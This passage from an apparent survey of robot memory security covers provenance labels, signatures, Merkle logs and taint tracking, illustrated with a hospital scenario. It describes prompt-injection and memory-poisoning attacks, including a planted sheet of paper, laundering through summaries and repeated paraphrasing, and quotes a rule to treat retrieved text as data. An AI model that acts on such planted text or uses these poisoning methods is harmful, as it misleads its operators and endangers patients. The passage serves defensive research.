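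He accepts that checking takes time and adds complexity, and suggests matching the amount of checking to how the robot will use the claim. In casual conversation, saying "I believe" may be enough. He draws these lessons from his work as an engineer building robots, without a controlled comparison.

Zhang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *WorldLines*, turn the distinction into a rule. Their memory system, ObsMem, passes every event through an observer gate before storing anything. Let $o_t$ be an event at time $t$, $V_t$ the set of people and robots able to perceive it, and $r$ the robot. The gate produces

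$$\Phi(o_t)=\begin{cases}\varnothing & \text{if } r\notin V_t,\\ \{e_t^{\text{obs}},\,e_t^{\text{rep}}\} & \text{if } r\in V_t \text{ and somebody else is speaking},\\ \{e_t^{\text{obs}}\} & \text{for anything else the robot can perceive}.\end{cases}$$

The robot stores an observed record, $e_t^{\text{obs}}$, for each event it could perceive and nothing for events it could not. If the event is an utterance by somebody else, the robot also stores a reported record, $e_t^{\text{rep}}$. For example, when Bob says that the laptop is on the sofa, the robot stores one record that it heard Bob speak and another containing his claim. When the robot itself puts the laptop on the sofa, it stores an observation and a state fact, "laptop.location = sofa".

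ObsMem keeps a permanent log of events, a current value and history for each state, and a list of commitments such as promises and reminders. A separate belief track shows how far the robot can rely on each state fact. For a fact such as the laptop's location, the software counts the pieces of contradicting evidence ($C$), the events since the last confirmation that may have changed the fact ($I$) and the actors in those events ($A$). It then gives the fact the first label whose condition holds:

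| Label | Condition |
|---|---|
| Contradicted | $C\ge 1$ |
| Uncertain | $I\ge\lambda_I$, or both $I\ge\lambda_m$ and $A\ge\lambda_A$ |
| Stale | $I\ge 1$, or the robot did not observe the fact directly |
| Fresh | None of the above |

The $\lambda$ values are fixed thresholds. A location the robot has just seen is fresh. One possible disturbance makes it stale, and several make it uncertain.

Under this rule, a reported fact can never be fresh. Bob's claim is stale as soon as he finishes speaking, so it gets the same label as an old sighting of something that may have been disturbed since. To tell the two apart, a planner must also read the provenance field. The rule also counts contradicting evidence regardless of its source. As written, it might let a false report mark a correct sighting as contradicted, so anyone the robot can hear could weaken a good record.

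### Testing ObsMem in simulated homes

To test the system, Zhang and colleagues built the WorldLines benchmark. A language model invents household projects lasting several days and proposes what the people and the robot do. Ordinary software checks that each action is possible, updates the simulated home and works out who could see what. The software then selects questions and planning tasks, each with a cutoff time and a chain of supporting events. A language model is used at this stage only to word the questions and tasks, and people check the answers to the memory questions.

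The evaluation compared ObsMem with four memory systems built around text or graphs. Each system could pass at most five records to the same answering model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, and GPT-4o graded the results. On a sample of 80 outputs, its grades matched the majority grade from five human raters 87.5% of the time.

On 310 memory questions, ObsMem scored 0.713 out of 1, compared with 0.575 for the best competitor, A-mem. On average, the records ObsMem returned covered 54% of the events needed for an answer, while those from the next best system, Mem0, covered 38%. On 21 planning tasks, ObsMem scored 0.684 and A-mem scored 0.542. A-mem did slightly better on questions about time, scoring 0.692 to ObsMem's 0.667.

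It is unclear how much of this comes from separating observations from reports, because no test removed only the reported records. The closest test hid the belief track during retrieval, which lowered the score on a set of 62 questions from 0.699 to 0.651. On the six questions that depended on events the robot had not witnessed, the score fell from 0.278 (five of 18 possible points) to zero, but six questions are too few to settle much.

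The simulator also gives ObsMem a correct list of who saw each event and which object was involved. A real robot would have to work these out from its sensors, and its mistakes would go into the record.

### Tying objects, places and events to evidence

BetaMem has more to offer on the pointer to raw evidence. Liu and colleagues write each state record as

$$s=(e,f,v,\mathcal{S},\mathcal{T},c,E,\nu,\sigma),\qquad \mathcal{T}=(I_{\text{valid}},t_{\text{obs}},t_{\text{commit}}).$$

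In an entry recording that a key is in a drawer, $e$ is the key, $f$ is its location and $v$ is the drawer. $\mathcal{S}$ is the spatial context and $\mathcal{T}$ contains the three times. The remaining fields are the confidence $c$, the source identifiers $E$, a revision number $\nu$ and the status $\sigma$.

In an example illustrating BetaMem, one person picks up a key from a table and hands it to another, who puts it in a drawer. BetaMem stores the pickup, the handover and the placement as separate events, each linked to the people involved and to the images and sound it was based on. It updates the key's own record after each event, and a place record links the drawer to a map. Shared identifiers connect the three kinds of record, so the software can trace "the key is in the drawer" back to the person who put it there and the frame that shows it. Sensors use a separate set of identifiers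 from the people and objects they record, which helps prevent the software from confusing a camera with the person it filmed.

The original images go into an archive of limited size, so the software may keep only a cropped or lower-quality version of an image, or delete it altogether. Each source therefore also has an availability status. After an image is deleted, the pointer still shows where the claim came from, but nobody can check the claim against the image.

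BetaMem's status field has five values: observed, inferred, conflicting, stale and unknown. None of them means "reported". The system distinguishes reports from observations elsewhere, by keeping the speaker's identity with each transcript and separating spoken intentions and reported outcomes from changes it observed. A planner that read only the status field would miss this distinction, so adding a sixth value for reported claims would be sensible.

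### Where the categories are hard to apply

ObsMem's gate would probably mislabel the claims on the sheet beside the lift as observations, because it creates a reported record only for an utterance, and a robot looking at a piece of paper is observing an object. A better rule would treat legible text as an utterance by an unknown speaker. Robot 1 would then store one observation, that a sheet by the main lift carries certain words, and two reported claims, that the lift is broken and that staff have approved the door.

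Such a record also prevents trust in the camera from being extended to the message. Robot 1's camera is trusted and did capture the sheet, but this is evidence only about the picture. The same applies to sound. If somebody plays a recording of a nurse's voice, the robot's microphone is the capture device, and the author of the message may be neither the nurse nor the person playing the recording.

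A camera captures pixels, and an object label such as "cup" is a model's interpretation of them. BetaMem marks claims that go beyond direct observation as inferred. Applied strictly, this rule would mark most of what a robot stores as inferred, since even a plain caption is a model's output. On a real robot, "observed" can reasonably mean only that the robot sensed the thing itself rather than relying on someone's statement about it.

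Even that weaker meaning fails for the sticker in Iranmanesh and Liu's simulated home, where the word "cup" on a piece of paper could produce the label. The record would list a camera and a vision model but would not show that a person had supplied the word. If the record also included the model's version, its score and the cropped picture, software could later check the crop for printed text. It could also find every label from a model that turned out to have this weakness.

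A summary can mix sources within one sentence, so the record needs a separate source for each claim. Suppose Robot 2 calls the main lift on Monday evening and it doesn't come. Robot 2's observation then supports the overnight line's claim that the lift is out of service, but only the sheet supports its claim of staff approval. A single source field for the whole line would either present Robot 2's test as support for the approval too or leave the test out.

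In BetaMem, summaries of speech link to the original utterances, with the time and speaker of each. When Liu and colleagues removed these links, accuracy on a set of questions about robot videos fell from 48.08% to 38.61%. The links restore the exact wording as well as the speaker, so provenance accounts for only part of the difference. The result still suggests that keeping a summary's sources can help a robot answer ordinary questions, even when no attacker is involved.

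### Who gave the command, and in what role

A remembered instruction needs more detail about people than an observation does. For example, the manager of Ward 5 might tell the fleet in March to leave linen at the ward's back entrance, then move to the finance office in September. If the entry records only her name, software that looks up her role after she moves will attribute the instruction to a finance officer. If the entry records only "ward manager", the software will attribute the instruction to her successor.

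The record therefore has to contain both her identity and the role she had at the time. PROV supports this by attaching the role to the link between a person and one activity, so a later change of job doesn't alter it:

```
wasAssociatedWith(linen_order, manager_07, -, [prov:role="ward manager"])
actedOnBehalfOf(manager_07, ward_5, linen_order)
```

The second line limits the delegation to this order, so it shows that she acted for the ward when she gave it, but not that she always does. W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013) leaves role names to each application, so the hospital would have to define "ward manager" and keep a dated list of who held the post.

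The entry should also record how the robot identified her, because a staff login, a badge and a familiar voice are not equally strong evidence, and her name alone doesn't show which one the robot relied on. It should include the order's scope, including which robots and deliveries it covers and when it ends. It should also name anyone who passed the order on, since a nurse who relays the manager's order is reporting a command, much as Bob reported where the laptop was.

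Finally, the record should include both the manager's exact words and the software's interpretation of them. In the robots that Khalastchi describes, a language model matched free speech to a set of approved command templates, and the software saved each match for reuse. He notes that a wrong match could become a persistent error. If the manager had said "the back entrance, just for today" and the robot stored only the template for a permanent drop-off point, the fleet would be following an order she never gave, even if every other field in the record were correct.

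## Authenticity: showing that data has not been altered

Authenticity means a reader can check who wrote a record and that nobody has changed it since. If the manager's linen order is stored in an ordinary database, anyone who can edit the database can change her name, her role or the drop-off point. The argument for provenance includes the claim that a system can record an entry's origin and protect that record, and protecting the record is easier than recording the origin.

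### Hashes and signatures

A hash function turns data of any length into a short value called a hash, which is 256 bits long for the common function SHA-256. Changing one letter of the data gives an unrelated hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash. A hash stored beside an entry reveals accidental damage, but an attacker who can rewrite the entry can also recompute the hash to match.

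A digital signature closes this gap because making one takes a private key $sk$, which each principal keeps secret. Anybody can check the signature with the matching public key $pk$. For a message $m$,

$$\sigma=\mathrm{Sign}_{sk}(m),\qquad \mathrm{Verify}_{pk}(m,\sigma)\in\{0,1\}.$$

*Memlineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) applies this to the memory of software agents. Every principal signs its own entries with Ed25519, a widely used signature scheme. For Robot 1's entry about the lift, the signature would cover the text, the writer, the time, an identifier and a random number used only once. It would also cover a hash of the camera frame, a hash of everything in the model's input at the time, a trust label, and a weighted list of the earlier entries behind this one. Because the signature covers the label, changing it from "external" to "trusted" in the database would make the entry fail verification.

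The list has no field for a position or a search vector. A robot could include the position in the signed text, but the vector normally sits in a separate search index. An attacker who swapped the vectors of two genuine entries could make the robot retrieve the wrong entry, and that entry's signature would still be valid. To prevent this, the robot would need to sign the vectors too, or recompute them from the signed text.

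A signature covers bytes, so the software must encode each entry in exactly one way, and different entries must produce different bytes. If it simply joined the fields together, "Room 1" followed by "2 boxes" would give the same bytes as "Room 12" followed by " boxes", and one signature would be valid for both deliveries. MemLineage avoids this with canonical CBOR, a binary format that stores the type and length of each value and fixes the order of the fields. The fixed order also prevents two programs from encoding the same entry differently and rejecting each other's valid signatures.

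Robot 4 can check Robot 1's signature only if it has the right public key. MemLineage keeps a registry of principals and their keys, and the retriever drops any entry that fails verification. The registry rejects a second registration of the same principal, and replacing a key is a separate operation. If a second registration silently overwrote the first, a partly trusted host could attach an attacker's key to an established identity. A fleet also has to keep its old public keys, or every entry signed before a key change would fail verification. When registering a key, a person still has to establish that it belongs to Robot 1.

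### A log that shows deletions

Signatures can't reveal a missing entry. If a porter reports that the sheet by the lift is a hoax and somebody deletes the report, every signature remaining in the store is still valid.

MemLineage therefore also adds each entry to a Merkle log, a structure that internet engineers standardised for public records of website certificates. The log hashes the entries, then hashes the hashes in pairs until one value, the root, remains. With four entries,

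$$h_i=H(eid_i\,\|\,\sigma_i),\qquad R=H\big(H(h_1\|h_2)\,\|\,H(h_3\|h_4)\big),$$

where $eid_i$ is the entry's identifier, $\|$ joins two values, and $R$ is the root. (The standard also adds a marker byte at each level, which the formula leaves out.) Changing or removing any entry changes $R$. To prove that the third entry is in the log, its keeper supplies $h_4$ and $H(h_1\|h_2)$. The checker computes the rest and compares the result with $R$. This is an inclusion proof, and it needs only about $\log_2 n$ hashes for $n$ entries, or 20 for a million.

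The proof is reliable only if the checker has a correct copy of the root. An attacker who controlled the host could build a new log with a new root, so a hospital should regularly send copies of the root to a machine that the robots can't overwrite. Ouyang and Hou evaluate a single host and note that a memory spread over several machines also needs a way for those machines to agree on the root.

To delete an entry, MemLineage appends a marker called a tombstone, which records the entry's identity and the reason for the deletion. The old hash stays in the log, so the deletion leaves evidence. Since the log holds only hashes, a hospital could presumably erase a patient's words from the store without breaking the log.

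On one processor core, the median time was 0.214 milliseconds to write an entry and 0.082 milliseconds to verify one. Checking the signature took nearly all of the verification time. Both times would be negligible for a robot that stores a caption every three seconds.

However, building inclusion proofs could become too slow as the log grows. Building one took 16.4 microseconds with 16 entries in the log and 298.7 with 256. That is 18 times as long for 16 times as many entries, so the time grew roughly in proportion to the log's size, not logarithmically as Ouyang and Hou describe. If that continued, a robot with a million entries would need more than a second per proof, and MemLineage checks one for every entry it retrieves. Storing the intermediate hashes instead of recomputing them should fix this.

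### From the lens to the memory

A signature protects an entry only after Robot 1 signs it. Before that, the camera frame the entry is based on passes through several other components, and each part of that path has its own protection.

| Stretch | Protection | What a successful check shows |
|---|---|---|
| Scene to image sensor | None | Nothing |
| Image sensor to processor | Authentication codes on the camera link | The pixels came from the expected sensor |
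| Processing on the robot | Secure boot and attestation | The robot started the expected software |
| One program to another | ROS 2 message security | An approved program sent the message |
| Exported image file | C2PA credentials | The protected parts of the file match what the key holder signed |
| Stored entry | Signature and Merkle log | The entry matches what its writer signed |

Many cameras send pixels to the processor over a link called CSI-2, normally without authentication. Jang (2025) points out in *Signing Right Away* that other hardware can therefore supply a false picture, which software on the device may then sign as genuine. The MIPI Alliance, the industry body behind CSI-2, now has a security framework for the link. The sensor and the processor authenticate each other, and the sensor then attaches a message authentication code to its data, a short value computed with a secret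 key the two share.

Robot support for the MIPI security framework is still mostly planned. MIPI Alliance's *What's New in MIPI Security* says the framework focused first on wired cameras in cars but is also relevant to machine vision, and MIPI Alliance's *MIPI CSE* lists robotics and drones as use cases. Many robot cameras use USB or Ethernet instead of CSI-2.

**The robot's computer.** In secure boot, each piece of start-up software checks the signature on the next before running it. Attestation lets another machine check which software the computer started. A protected chip, such as a trusted platform module (TPM), signs a report of that software, and the other machine compares the report with the expected values. *SensorGuard-RV* (2026) describes earlier designs that used a TPM to attest to the software that collected a sensor reading. One of them also covered the sensor's configuration.

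The survey *From bits to atoms* (2026) notes that an authenticated device may still be running altered software. It adds that the weights of a robot's learned model usually load after boot and need a separate check. In the hospital, the model that reads signs would need this check.

The clearest support for detecting altered data in robots is in ROS 2, a common open-source framework in which a robot's programs exchange messages. ROS 2 sends them through the Data Distribution Service (DDS), a messaging standard with a security extension, and its tools for using that extension are called SROS2. *ROS 2 DDS-Security integration* (Fazzari, 2019) explains that each process has a private key, a certificate that ties its public key to a name, and a signed list of what it may read and send. Robot 1's camera program, for example, could have permission only to publish images.

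The protection is off by default. According to ROS 2's documentation, a badly configured program starts without it even when security is on, unless the operator chooses strict enforcement. Secured programs do not communicate with unsecured ones, so if the badly configured program runs a camera, the secured programs will probably receive no images from it.

Even when ROS 2 security works, it produces nothing useful to store with a memory. According to *Robot Operating System 2* (2022), it protects messages with symmetric keys, so the receiver holds the same key as the sender. The receiver can check a message on arrival but can't later prove to anyone else who sent it, because it could have made the message itself. Receivers that share a key could also impersonate the sender to one another. DDS offers separate codes for each receiver, but OMG's *DDS-SECURITY 1.1 RTF*, a record of changes to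 the standard, notes that a sender with many receivers may share codes between them, which weakens the proof of origin. The captioning program therefore has to sign its own entry. DDS also defines message tags that would suit provenance, but Fazzari explains that ROS 2 doesn't use them because not every DDS product supports them.

The guarantees begin only when a message enters the protected software, so the software treats data falsified earlier as genuine. *Seeing is Not Believing* (Shen, Geng and colleagues, 2026) confirmed this on a physical robot arm.

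The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes a specification for signed statements that are attached to an image or other media file and describe its origin and edits. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) dates the first consumer camera with C2PA to October 2023, and notes that screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads strip these statements. An image without them has therefore not necessarily been tampered with.

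C2PA is currently a poor fit for robot memory. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) found that an attacker can replace a file's trusted timestamp without detection. They also changed the location in a photograph from a Pixel 10 Pro phone, and a validator accepted the altered file because the phone leaves the location outside the protected part of the file. A robot's memory relies most on time and place. They discuss cameras, phones and checking tools, not robots. A hospital might still use C2PA for pictures that its robots receive from outside, such as a photograph of a blocked corridor, as long as it treats the credentials as only one piece of evidence.

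These protections don't cover the caption that a model writes for the frame, because a signature on the image verifies only the image. Robot 1 has to sign the caption as a new entry that includes the frame's hash, which ties the caption to that image. The hash doesn't show that the caption is correct, but anyone who still has the frame can confirm that it is the right image and check the caption against it.

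The link also breaks if BetaMem keeps only a cropped or lower-quality copy of an image, because the copy's hash won't match the original's. Before deleting the original, the software would have to hash the copy and sign a statement that it came from the original.

### Tying an order to a person

Speech is the weakest evidence of who gave an instruction. Some voice assistants try to detect whether speech is meant for them, which helps them ignore overheard conversation. But *From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions* (2026), a survey of audio-controlled agents, notes that this neither authenticates the speaker nor shows that the speaker is allowed to give the order. Speaker verification compares the voice with a model made when the person enrolled. It produces a score for how likely it is that the speaker is that person, and a recording or cloned voice can raise that score. The survey lists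 defences that make impersonation less likely, such as marking synthetic speech and checking that a live person is speaking.

Where the check happens also matters. *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots* (2026) tests a prompt that tells the robot to act only on audio that matches the registered operator's voice profile, which leaves the language model to enforce the rule. Ordinary software could instead withhold unmatched speech from the planner or mark it as coming from an unknown speaker.

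*From Intent to Action* (2026) suggests that unlocking a car's doors by voice command may need confirmation if the speaker is unauthenticated. In a hospital, the confirmation should come through another channel, such as a badge reader, because a second reply from the same voice adds little assurance.

A login usually ties a typed order to an account. On a ward where staff share a terminal, that account may belong to the previous user. Similarly, a badge scan identifies the card rather than the person holding it.

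The strongest tie is a signature on the order itself. Chepuri and Srivastava (2026), in *AuthGuard-R*, have the operator sign a structured mission, which might allow Robot 4 to carry one package from the pharmacy to a particular nurse station before 14:30. The software shows the operator the structured version before signing, and that version controls the robot. The original sentence remains only as an explanation. The operator signs

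$$H(\mathsf{tag}\,\|\,\mathrm{Encode}(M)),$$

where $M$ is the mission and $\mathsf{tag}$ is a fixed label for this kind of message. The label prevents software from accepting a signature on something else, such as a memory entry, as a signature on a mission. Naming the robot stops somebody from sending Robot 4's mission to Robot 1, and a single-use number with an expiry time stops them from sending it again tomorrow.

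The signature ties the order to a key, and to a person only if nobody else can use that key. Chepuri and Srivastava also acknowledge that the software translating the request may select the wrong object. If the operator did not notice the error on the screen, they would sign the wrong order.

### Stolen keys, compromised devices and unsigned sensors

Anyone who steals Robot 1's private key can write entries that every other robot accepts as Robot 1's. MemLineage's guarantees do not cover stolen keys, but signing keys have been extracted from cameras. Jang cites a security firm that extracted them from the firmware of Canon and Nikon models.

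The usual solution is to keep the signing key in a chip that signs data without releasing the key. *An Architecture for Distributed Digital Identities in the Physical World* (2025) favors simple chips such as TPMs for embedded sensors, because simpler hardware is supposedly more secure. In May 2023, a post on the Open Robotics forum announced a proposal for ROS 2 to support PKCS #11, a standard interface to such chips.

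If a key leaks, the fleet has to revoke it, and every robot has to check for revocation. Nikon revoked a certificate in November 2025 after a photographer used a camera to sign an AI-generated image. Months later, Golaszewski and colleagues found that one Adobe validator still reported the signature as valid, and the C2PA specifications make checking for revocation optional. The DDS Foundation (2024) announced support for revocation in version 1.2 of DDS Security. This support was needed because, as *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) describes, design flaws published in 2022 let SROS2 participants keep access without authorisation.

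A certificate authority is the key pair that signs everyone's certificates, and ROS 2's *Understanding the security keystore* explains that a whole fleet may share one. Stealing its private key would be worse than stealing a robot's key, because the thief could create new identities that every robot trusts. The authority's private key should therefore stay off the robots.

The Merkle log helps limit the damage. If the hospital stored a copy of the root on Sunday and the theft happened on Monday, inclusion proofs against Sunday's root identify the older entries. The thief can backdate a new entry but can't put it under the old root. The hospital can keep Robot 1's earlier memories and discard or recheck the rest.

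A compromised device is harder to deal with because it signs false data with its own valid key. Attestation can reveal changed software, but coverage is uneven. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026), a study of malware in laser range sensors, notes that sensors may lack secure boot even when the main computer has it. Code signing typically leaves out calibration tables, which affect what a sensor reports. If attackers alter the firmware before the manufacturer signs it, the malicious code carries a valid signature.

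The better defence is to check the device's data against a source the attacker doesn't control, such as a different type of sensor or another robot. In the hospital, this works for the state of the lift but not for the staff approval.

Older sensors often can't sign their data. The first trusted computer that receives the data can sign it instead, and the entry should then show that protection began at that computer and doesn't cover the cable from the sensor. Another option is to use the sensor's physical characteristics. *The Birthmark Standard* (2026) identifies a camera from small fixed differences between its pixels, without a key inside the sensor. This is evidence of which camera took a picture, but not of what was in front of it.

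### The sheet passes every check

Suppose Robot 1's camera is authentic, its software is unmodified, and its key is safe. It photographs the sheet by the lift, reads the words correctly, and signs an entry that includes a hash of the frame. On Tuesday Robot 4 verifies the signature and the inclusion proof, and both are valid. The message is still the attacker's, because the attacker changed what was on the wall before any of these protections applied.

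The signature does protect the record that these words were text in the scene, by an unknown author. Nobody can later change the source to "facilities office" without detection. But if Robot 1's software had filed the approval as the robot's own observation, the signature would have protected that mistake equally well. A system can therefore protect the record of an entry's origin well and with little overhead, but whether the record is right depends on the software that fills in the fields.

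Signing stops an attacker who can only write directly to the store and has no registered key. In Ouyang and Hou's tests, this was the only one of three attacks that signatures and a log stopped on their own. To get past signing, an attacker needs a registered principal to write the entry. The hospital's overnight summariser is a registered principal, and it signs its line about the loading-dock door with its own valid key.

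## Lineage: keeping the origin attached through summaries

The overnight summariser saved the line about the loading-dock door under its own signature, which shows who wrote the line but not that the claim came from a sheet of paper. Hiding an outside origin this way is laundering, and it can happen without anyone attacking the summariser.

An attacker can also exploit the loss of origin in summaries. Ouyang and Hou describe an attack in which someone leaves ordinary prose where an agent will read it, with no command or trigger phrase. In later sessions the agent retrieves the text, paraphrases it and saves the result, perhaps several times. Eventually the agent retrieves the latest version while handling an unrelated request, and the model acts on it. Every saved version is a genuine, correctly signed output of the agent.

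Rewriting a claim can hide its origin and make it more convincing. Lin and colleagues point out that a summariser that is fully authorised to write can turn a tentative claim into an apparent fact. They cite tests by Mao and colleagues in which assistants' notes sometimes expressed a user's claim more confidently than the user had. When the experimenters edited those notes, the assistants relied on the claim less in later sessions.

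Derived entries can also do harm after the original is gone. In a study of agents that build new skills from old ones, which Lin and colleagues also cite, removing the harmful source skills recovered little of the lost performance, while also removing the skills built from them recovered more. If the hospital deleted only Robot 1's entry on Tuesday morning, Robot 4 would still have the line from the summary.

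The remedy is to record lineage, the chain of earlier entries that an entry came from. If the summary's record lists Robot 1's entry as a parent, software can trace the approval back to a piece of paper. The software then needs a rule for how much the parent's label should affect the new entry.

### Taint tracking and information-flow control

Programmers have long used taint tracking for a similar problem in ordinary software. A monitoring tool marks data from an untrusted source as tainted, along with everything the program computes from it. Information-flow control adds rules about where marked data may go, such as a ban on using tainted data to choose the recipient of a payment. The tool can follow values from one memory location to the next in an ordinary program, but a language model may reword a sentence completely, leaving no copied text to follow.

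Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, avoid having to work out what the model used. Their planner, Fides, labels every piece of data trusted ($T$) or untrusted ($U$), and combines labels with an operation called a join, written $\sqcup$:

$$T\sqcup T=T,\qquad T\sqcup U=U.$$

The model's output is labeled with the join of the labels on everything in its input. A label can also be a set of possible contributors, and the join is then the union of the sets. The label on text based on the pharmacist's request and the sheet would list both the pharmacist and the sheet's unknown author.

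This is safe but severe, because one untrusted item taints everything the model writes afterwards. Fides therefore keeps untrusted results out of the planner's input. It stores each one in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name, which the planner can pass to a tool. If the planner needs to know something about the contents, a separate model with no tools can read them and return a restricted answer, such as yes or no. Robot 4's planner could learn that a note reports a broken lift without ever reading the sentence about the loading dock. (The version that Costa and colleagues tested left out the restricted answers.)

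The Fides evaluation used AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks with hostile instructions planted in the data. Using GPT-4o and no policy checks, a basic planner carried out 152 of the attacks. With checks based on the labels, no attack succeeded against any planner. However, averaged over the four settings, the checks cut the basic planner's completed tasks from about 84% to 42%, while Fides completed 50% with the same checks.

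In Fides's formal model, anything a tool writes to storage gets a label that combines the labels of the call, its arguments and everything the tool read, so an untrusted summary stored on Monday would still be labelled untrusted on Tuesday. In the tested software, however, a wrapper around each tool assigns labels when the tool reads data, so a retrieved summary's label would depend on how the memory tool's wrapper was configured. If the wrapper marked all memories as trusted, a summary of the untrusted sheet would come back as trusted. If it marked them all as untrusted, the robot could take no sensitive action based on anything it remembered.

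Ouyang and Hou write that Fides erases its labels at the end of each run, a description that fits the tested software better than the formal model. They searched AgentDojo's 97 user tasks and found none that carry memory from one session to another, so AgentDojo couldn't have exposed the problem.

### NeuroTaint

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, which is designed to keep labels across sessions. When an agent saves something, NeuroTaint saves the labels with it, and when the session ends, it writes its whole graph of sources to disk. In one example, an assistant stores a confidential revenue forecast and uses it in a report three days later. NeuroTaint restores the forecast's original label on retrieval and connects it to the report. Fides, as run in the paper, had no record of the earlier session.

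A restored label shows only that the agent had access to the source. To find out whether the source affected a sensitive action, NeuroTaint compares the source text with the action's arguments, looking for exact copies, partial overlap and similar meaning. If it finds no match, it asks a language model whether the agent would have made the same call with neutral text in place of the source. A robot would depend heavily on this last check, since a command like "go to (14.2, 3.0)" shares no words with the text on a sheet of paper.

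On TaintBench, a set of 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks, NeuroTaint found 187 of the 200 cases in which outside content reached or influenced an action, and raised 16 false alarms. Fides found 108 and raised 106 false alarms. F1, a standard score that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.928 for NeuroTaint and 0.522 for Fides.

The size of the gap is hard to interpret. Cai and colleagues built the benchmark themselves, and it rewards a system for establishing whether content really got through. Fides is designed to block any action that an untrusted source might have shaped, so many of its false alarms are intended behaviour. It also flagged nothing on four of the 20 frameworks, possibly because of how the test connected it to them.

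NeuroTaint's errors are more useful for judging robot memory. Rewording caused ten of its 13 misses. Seven of those involved repeated paraphrasing, and two involved material that had passed between sessions or agents. Its detection rate was lowest on Mem0, a persistent memory library, where it found seven of ten flows. So even when the saved label comes back intact, rewording can hide the evidence that the source had an effect.

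NeuroTaint examines a log after the agent has acted, so it could explain a delivery through the yard but couldn't prevent it. Its labels are also unsigned, and Ouyang and Hou note that anyone able to edit the store could change them. Wang and colleagues list both Fides and NeuroTaint as preprints without peer review, and advise readers to give conclusions in this area less weight than those about better-established work.

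### MemLineage's rule

The parent lists in MemLineage's signed entries link the entries into a graph. A link runs from an entry $p$ to a later entry $c$ if $p$ was in the language model's input when the model wrote $c$. Each link has a weight $w(p,c)$ between 0 and 1, an estimate of how much $p$ influenced $c$.

Trust labels are numbers, and higher numbers are less safe.

| Value | Label | In the hospital |
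|---|---|---|
| 0 | Trusted | The ward manager's signed linen order |
| 1 | Derived, trusted | A summary of trusted entries |
| 2 | Derived, untrusted | A summary that draws on an outside source |
| 3 | External | Robot 1's entry with the words on the sheet |

The software computes a derived entry's label from its parents:

$$\mathrm{trust}(c)=\max_{p\in P_c}\ \mathbf{1}[w(p,c)>\tau]\cdot\mathrm{trust}(p).$$

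Here $P_c$ is the set of parents and $\tau$ is a threshold the operator chooses. The bracketed term is 1 if the parent's influence exceeds $\tau$ and 0 otherwise, which excludes weak parents. The maximum then selects the least safe remaining parent.

Suppose the overnight line has two parents, Robot 1's entry about the sheet ($\mathrm{trust}=3$, $w=0.9$) and Robot 2's failed attempt to call the lift ($\mathrm{trust}=0$, $w=0.8$). With $\tau=0.30$, both parents count, and the line gets $\max(3,0)=3$. Robot 2's observation can't lower that value, however many robots repeat it. Applied literally, the formula copies the worst value, so it never produces a 1 or a 2 from parents labelled 0 and 3. In one of Ouyang and Hou's tests, a summary of an external document was also labelled external.

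The rule also has no way to clear an entry. If the facilities office later confirmed the approval, adding its confirmation as another parent would leave the maximum at 3. The office would have to write a new entry instead.

Ouyang and Hou prove that an untrusted label persists under this rule. For any path of links $p_0\to p_1\to\dots\to p_k=c$, if every link has $w(p_i,p_{i+1})>\tau$ and $\mathrm{trust}(p_0)\ge 2$, then $\mathrm{trust}(c)\ge 2$.

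The proof is by induction on the number of links, $k$. With no links, $c$ is $p_0$ itself, and the claim is true by assumption. Suppose the claim holds for paths of $k-1$ links, so $\mathrm{trust}(p_{k-1})\ge 2$. The last link's weight exceeds $\tau$, which makes the bracketed term 1, so $p_{k-1}$ contributes its full value to the maximum. A maximum is at least as large as each of its terms, so $\mathrm{trust}(p_k)\ge 2$.

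The theorem adds little to the rule, and its practical value depends almost entirely on the condition. Along a single chain, the label survives only if every weight is above $\tau$. Underestimating one link can therefore be enough to lose the label, and strong later links can't restore it.

### Estimating a parent's influence

Ouyang and Hou propose three ways to set the weights.

| Method | How it sets $w$ | Advantage | Weakness |
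|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 1 for everything in the model's input | Never underestimates a recorded parent | Marks too much as untrusted |
| LMSelfEval | A second language model scores each parent from 0 to 1 | Can ignore parents that had no effect | The scores may be wrong, and an attacker may influence them |
| AttnAttr | Adds up how much attention the model paid to each parent | Uses the model's internal calculations | Needs access to those calculations, and remains untested |

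The coarse method costs almost nothing, and it keeps the label for any threshold below 1. Its drawback grows with the length of the summary. If one stored entry in a hundred came from text in the scene, a summary of 200 randomly chosen entries would include at least one such entry with probability

$$1-0.99^{200}\approx 0.87.$$

Most overnight summaries would then count entirely as external, including lines about floors and batteries unrelated to any sign. Storing each line as a separate entry wouldn't help by itself, because the model had all 200 entries in its input when it wrote each line.

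The scoring method is meant to avoid this by giving the sheet a high weight for the line about the door and a low one for the line about batteries. It needs another model call for each write, and the scoring model has to read the attacker's text. To make manipulation harder, Ouyang and Hou pass each candidate parent as a quoted value in a structured message and tell the model to treat these values as data, never instructions. They also limit the model to 20 candidates and 2,000 bytes from each. A robot that stores a caption every three seconds reaches 20 entries in a minute, so the summariser would have to work in very small batches or leave most parents without a score.

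If the connection to the scoring model fails, the software assigns a low weight, which Ouyang and Hou describe as the safe choice. But their rule excludes a low-weight parent from consideration unless $\tau$ is lower still. A network fault during the overnight summary could therefore cause the sheet to be ignored as a source, even with no attacker involved.

AttnAttr would use attention, the numbers that determine how strongly a model draws on each earlier token as it writes. Commercial models usually don't expose these numbers to customers, but a robot maker running its own open model could read them.

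### How many summaries the label survives

To study the threshold, Ouyang and Hou replaced the scoring model with a script that becomes less confident at each step. The weight of link $k$ is

$$w_k=0.9\cdot 0.7^{\,k-1}.$$

Suppose that the hospital's software keeps condensing the line about the loading dock in this way, with $\tau=0.30$.

| Link | New entry | Weight | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monday's overnight summary | 0.900 | External |
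| 2 | The week's summary | 0.630 | External |
| 3 | A monthly delivery guide | 0.441 | External |
| 4 | A shorter guide for new robots | about 0.309 | External, narrowly |
| 5 | A standing rule about routes | about 0.216 | Trusted |

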